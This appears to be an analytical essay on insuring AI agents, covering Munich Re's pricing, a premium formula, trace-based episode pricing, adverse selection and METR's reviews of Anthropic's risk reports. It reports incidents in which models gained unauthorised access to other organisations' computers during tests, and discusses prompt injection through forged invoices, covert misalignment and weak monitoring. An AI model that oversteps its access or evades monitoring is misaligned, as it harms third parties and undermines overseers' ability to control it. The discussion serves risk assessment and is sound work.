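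Only insurers that openly cover AI have a method to examine, because an insurer that excludes the risk needs no evidence about the agent, and one whose policies don't mention AI hasn't collected any. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) includes the argument that underwriters might refuse to insure some customers at all if they couldn't exclude AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries about the effect of that retreat on businesses that want to use AI.

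These insurers can't learn much from public records of harm. Of 713 incidents that RAND examined, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of 249 lawsuits were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. According to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), businesses that merely use AI, like the retailer and the bank, barely appear in the data.

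### How Munich Re prices underperformance

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, wrote its first AI policy in 2018 for a fraud-detection model. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. The company first examines how the developer built and maintains the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability.

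One of the company's examples is a guarantee that a fraud detector will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Suppose the detector missed 80 of the last 10,000 frauds and will face another 10,000 next year, and the insurer pays $1 million if it misses more than 100. If the true miss rate is exactly 0.8%, the chance of a payout is about 1.3% and the expected loss is $13,000. But 80 misses give only an estimate of the true rate, and allowing for that parameter uncertainty raises the chance to about 6% and the expected loss to about $60,000. The insurer can calculate these figures without knowing why the detector misses frauds, as long as next year's frauds resemble the last 10,000.

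Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper from the time of GPT-4, extends the method to language models. Because a model may do well at one task and badly at another, Munich Re wants each evaluation to cover a single task. The developer has to define which inputs the model will accept and what counts as an error, then test the model on the whole range of inputs or a representative sample. For the retailer, the task might be answering refund requests in English, and an error might be any promise that isn't in the returns policy.

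This is a track record with a known exposure, so it has the usual weakness for a trigger as rare as the bank's.

For leaks of private data, Munich Re proposes simulating many attacks and using the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. The insurer would also need to know how many real attacks to expect. If 2% of attacks succeed, 500 attacks a year would produce 10 leaks and 50,000 would produce 1,000.

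The white paper also describes pricing from a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the probability that a model will reveal sensitive data, and Munich Re says it can base insurance on such probabilities. Like the compact proofs for very small transformers, this guarantee limits how often something goes wrong, but it comes from how the developer trained the model, so nobody has to work out the model's circuits.

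Munich Re mentions one use for a model's internals. Many questions have no single correct answer, so a tester could define the expected answer by its encoding inside the model instead of by its exact words. That would help grade the test, but it wouldn't explain why the model failed.

If the developer builds its product on another company's model, an update to that model can make the test results obsolete. Munich Re proposes responding by pausing the cover, changing the guaranteed level of performance or changing the fee. These terms protect the insurer well, but a pause leaves the customer without insurance just when the model has become less reliable.

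### From test scores to a premium

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, proposes a more general pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three are adjustments for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that many policyholders will lose at once. Suppose the retailer's insurer takes 10% off for good safeguards, makes no adjustment for retail, adds 20% for accumulation and wants a 10% profit margin:

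($4,000 × 1/20,000 × 1,000,000 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 1.2) / 0.9 = $240,000

The proposal takes the probability from performance evaluations, which substitute for claims data until insurers have enough claims. Evaluations improve on an industry average because they describe this particular agent and its current version. Exposure would ideally come from usage records, such as the number of calls the agent makes to its underlying model, instead of the retailer's revenue.

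Insurers estimate severity partly from the cost of similar mistakes by people. If a chatbot copies a protected text, for example, the legal cost should be much the same as if an employee had done it. Red teaming shows only that losses can be at least as bad as the worst failure testers cause, although it is supposed to set an upper limit on severity. If testers get the bank's agent to misdirect $2 million, a $100 million mistake may still be possible. A payment cap enforced by ordinary software would set an upper limit, if the software works and the agent can't split a large payment into many small ones.

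The safeguard adjustment could count a safeguard twice. Suppose the retailer adds a filter that blocks half of all wrongful refunds, and testers measure one claim per 20,000 tasks with the filter on. That rate already includes the filter's benefit. If the insurer then gives a further 25% discount for having a filter, the premium falls from $240,000 to $180,000 even though the expected losses haven't changed.

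An extra discount makes more sense for a safeguard that protects against attacks the tests didn't include. The proposal's example is CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that text in a forged invoice can't take control of the agent. A filter that looks for suspicious wording can't guarantee this, because an attacker can keep rewording the invoice. An engineer can examine CaMeL's design without understanding the language model, much as a nuclear inspector can examine a pump. According to the proposal, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports.

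The formula is a sketch, and it omits a cost that matters for rare losses. It gives the retailer's scattered mistakes and its rare repeated fault the same premium, although the risk load was $10,000 for the mistakes and $110,000 for the fault. The accumulation term doesn't fix this, because it covers losses shared between policyholders, not a bad year for one of them.

Several of the people behind the proposal could profit from it. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, one of the standards the proposal compares. The text discloses that three authors work for AIUC, but the title page lists four. Others work for insurers, brokers, a risk-modelling company, Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposal discloses the conflict over AIUC-1 and describes that standard's disadvantages as well as its strengths. But no published record of premiums and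 claims supports the formula, and a company that sells both testing and insurance has a reason to think that testing makes a risk insurable.

### Pricing from what the agent did

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, proposed using traces, which are records of an agent's messages and tool calls. They argue that an insurer should price each episode, meaning one task for one customer, because the same action can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. Their rules score each action on five qualities, the most important being how hard it is to reverse. Reading a file scores zero because it can't cause a claim by itself. The rules then combine the scores with the customer's details and the policy terms:

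expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average insured amount

Here p is the chance of a loss, v reflects how clearly the agent caused it, ρ is the share the customer keeps, and the insured amount is the loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit. Suppose the retailer's agent is about to issue a $4,000 refund that has a 10% chance of being wrong. With v at 0.9, a 20% customer share and a $500 deductible, the expected claim is:

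10% × 0.9 × 80% × $3,500 = $252

A $10 human check that catches half of wrongful refunds would save the insurer $126, so it would be worth doing. The insurer would pay nothing on a $20 refund anyway, because the loss is below the deductible.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 synthetic episodes and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. On the synthetic episodes, the average pricing error fell from $17,700 with one price for everyone to $569 with trace-based prices. This is weak evidence of how well the method would predict real claims, because the researchers generated the losses with their own rules, which use the traces as an input. A pricing method that also uses the traces should predict those losses well.

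The dollar amounts are assumptions based on 31 public cases, not insurance claims. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which Xu and colleagues take as support for the rules but not for the size of the losses. They present the results as a way to compare pricing policies, not as final rates.

The score did less well when checked against real outcomes. On 5,000 coding traces, it ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that read the raw sequence of actions did so 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because customers and claims adjusters can inspect the reasons behind it, but those reasons explain the insurer's pricing model, not the agent.

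The experiment also measured loss prevention separately from pricing. More accurate premiums did not change the tail losses. When the traces triggered human review before a risky action, the 95% TVaR on the coding traces fell by 72%, to about $3,100 per episode, and people reviewed only 18.8% of episodes. These figures also use the assumed losses, so the dollar reduction is less certain than the general point that a trace can reduce a loss only if somebody acts on it in time.

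An insurer needs an agent's past traces to set a premium, and a new agent has none. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, much as Munich Re asks for a single task. The retailer's refund agent could qualify, but an agent that sets its own goals would not.

### Do insurers ask for explanations?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a list of what underwriters should ask about an agent. It covers how much the agent can do without approval, its technical safeguards, its test and incident logs, and how often people override it. It does not ask for feature attributions, written reasoning or an analysis of the model's internals. The closest item is a question about observability tools, which might record the agent's reasoning along with its actions. This is a proposed list and not an insurer's application form, so individual insurers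 may ask for more. (A question about AI on a form may have another purpose, because some insurers use application questions to narrow their cover, as Fenwick, a law firm, points out.)

The proposal also compares how four AI standards deal with hallucinations, which are false statements by a model.

| Standard | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Filters, citations that users can see, and a passing score in outside tests |
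| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended technical safeguards, none of them compulsory |
| STAR for AI | A general check on outputs |
| ISO 42001 | Documented checks that the system works, with no specific method |

None of these measures requires anyone to explain how the model produced a false statement. A citation lets the user check a claim against a source, but it doesn't show how the model produced the claim. The model could have made up the claim and attached the citation afterwards.

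The proposal suggests that some of the most useful information is who manages AI risk at the company and whether they can explain the safeguards on its agents. One test is whether they know the "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of the following: read untrusted text, see private data, and act on the outside world. The retailer's agent does all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An underwriter could learn this in a short conversation, without examining the model, and ask the retailer to require human approval for refunds.

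### Will actuarial models always lag behind?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that actuarial models will lag behind AI agents. It puts the doubling time for the length of tasks agents can complete at four months. At that rate, a two-year-old insurance claim involves an agent that could only complete tasks 1/64 as long as today's agents can. The paper therefore proposes that insurers rely more on tests of current agents and repeat them often.

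Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much of the liability without mentioning AI, and that AI-specific cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance in the United States grew from very little to a $16.6 billion business.

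They may well be right about the size of the market, but a market can grow without accurate estimates of rare losses, as the cyber market did. One reason is that an insurer can limit what it pays. Standalone AI policies currently offer at most $50 million, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If the bank bought that much cover for its possible $100 million loss, the insurer's expected loss would fall from $595,000 to $297,500 and its 99.5% TVaR from $100 million to $50 million. Even a clear result from the best AuditBench tool lowered the TVaR only to $67 million. The limit protects the insurer better than the audit does and requires no knowledge of the agent, but it leaves the bank to bear the other $50 million.

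So insurers could sell a lot of AI cover while actuarial models lag, provided their customers keep most of the risk of very large losses. Better evidence matters most to a bank that wants to insure the whole $100 million.

### When the customer chooses what to show

Insurers usually get their evidence from the customer, often through a questionnaire. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that customers often answer wrongly, either by mistake or on purpose, and that an annual form can't keep up with an agent that changes every month. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Nearly half of those surveyed in the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, whereas only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. ("Adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", so the gap may be smaller than it looks.)

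Poor information leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. At $4,000 a claim, the retailers whose agents average 25 claims a year have expected losses of $100,000, and those whose agents average 75 have expected losses of $300,000. If the two kinds are equally common, an insurer that can't tell them apart must charge at least $200,000 to break even. But if the safer retailers will pay no more than $150,000, they won't buy, and the insurer will lose an average of $100,000 a year on each of the others.

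A reliable test would let the insurer offer the safer retailers a lower price. Adverse selection is less clearly a problem for insurance against the bank's hidden flaw, because the bank may know no more about the flaw than the insurer does. The model's supplier may know more than either, but it isn't a party to the policy.

Selective disclosure is a separate problem. As an earlier example showed, a favourable result is much less informative if the bank commissioned five examinations and forwarded only that one. If each bank can have only one examination but may keep the result secret, a favourable result is as informative as it would be if disclosure were mandatory, but the insurer has to decide what to infer when a bank discloses nothing.

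In a hypothetical group of 2,000 banks, half commission an examination. The other 1,000 have no result to report, and 50 of them have flawed agents. Of the 1,000 examined banks, 135 do not get a clear result and do not disclose this, and 40 of those have flawed agents. That makes 90 flawed agents among 1,135 silent banks, or 7.9%, so the insurer should raise its expected loss from a silent bank from $595,000 to about $885,000. If the insurer required every applicant to have an examination, only banks with a bad result would stay silent, and the estimate for a silent bank would rise to $3.03 million.

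Independent testers can help, but someone has to check them too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance services, and says that few, if any, are certified by the national accreditation body.

Even an honest company can give an insurer an incomplete track record. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of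 them, and found no other incidents as serious.

An insurer given the July count would have been missing one incident, with little chance of finding out. It would also have had trouble choosing the exposure to measure the incidents against. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be a very low rate, but in most of those transcripts the model had no such opportunity. The number of wrongly configured tests would be a better denominator for estimating what a model does when it has the opportunity.

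### What METR could see and the public couldn't

METR's safety review of Anthropic is an example of outsiders trying to check a developer's evidence. The reviewers considered the risk of catastrophic harm but did not estimate a claim rate or a loss in dollars, as an insurance valuation would. A model with a low risk of catastrophe could still issue thousands of wrongful refunds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Part of the argument is that the models weren't very good at acting covertly. Anthropic also relies on experience with earlier models, tests for hidden misalignment, and monitoring and other safeguards that could stop a misaligned model.

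Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they found some of the evidence much more persuasive than the rest.

| Evidence | METR's view | A rough equivalent for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the models could do | The main reason to think the risk was low | A cap on the size of payments |
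| Evidence that the models were not misaligned | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence | A clear result from the examiners |
| Monitoring | Weaker than the public evidence suggested | The separate check on each payment |

The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In an actuary's terms, they doubted that a reassuring result had a likelihood ratio far below 1, because a dangerous model might have produced the same result.

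Their view of the monitoring depended on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Someone who read only that version would probably have overrated the monitoring. A similar mistake could be expensive for the bank's insurer. If public documents suggest that the separate check on payments catches nine in ten misread account numbers, but it catches only seven, the expected loss in the earlier example is $3 million a year instead of $1 million.

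Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they were mostly judging Anthropic's account of the evidence, not the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes after its feedback and kept their conclusions. That disclosure helps because readers can't otherwise tell whether a developer has edited a favourable review.

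METR had much more access for two assessments, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

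METR's greater access did not make the evidence public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. An insurer might learn more by signing a confidentiality agreement or by hiring an evaluator that already has access. If it hired an evaluator, it would depend on the evaluator's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

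The same assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This faster improvement weakens the most persuasive evidence in the October review, because a limit on what a model can do lasts only until a more capable model replaces it. An insurer that relied on such a limit would need the right to change the price or end the cover when the supplier released a new model, as Munich Re proposes.
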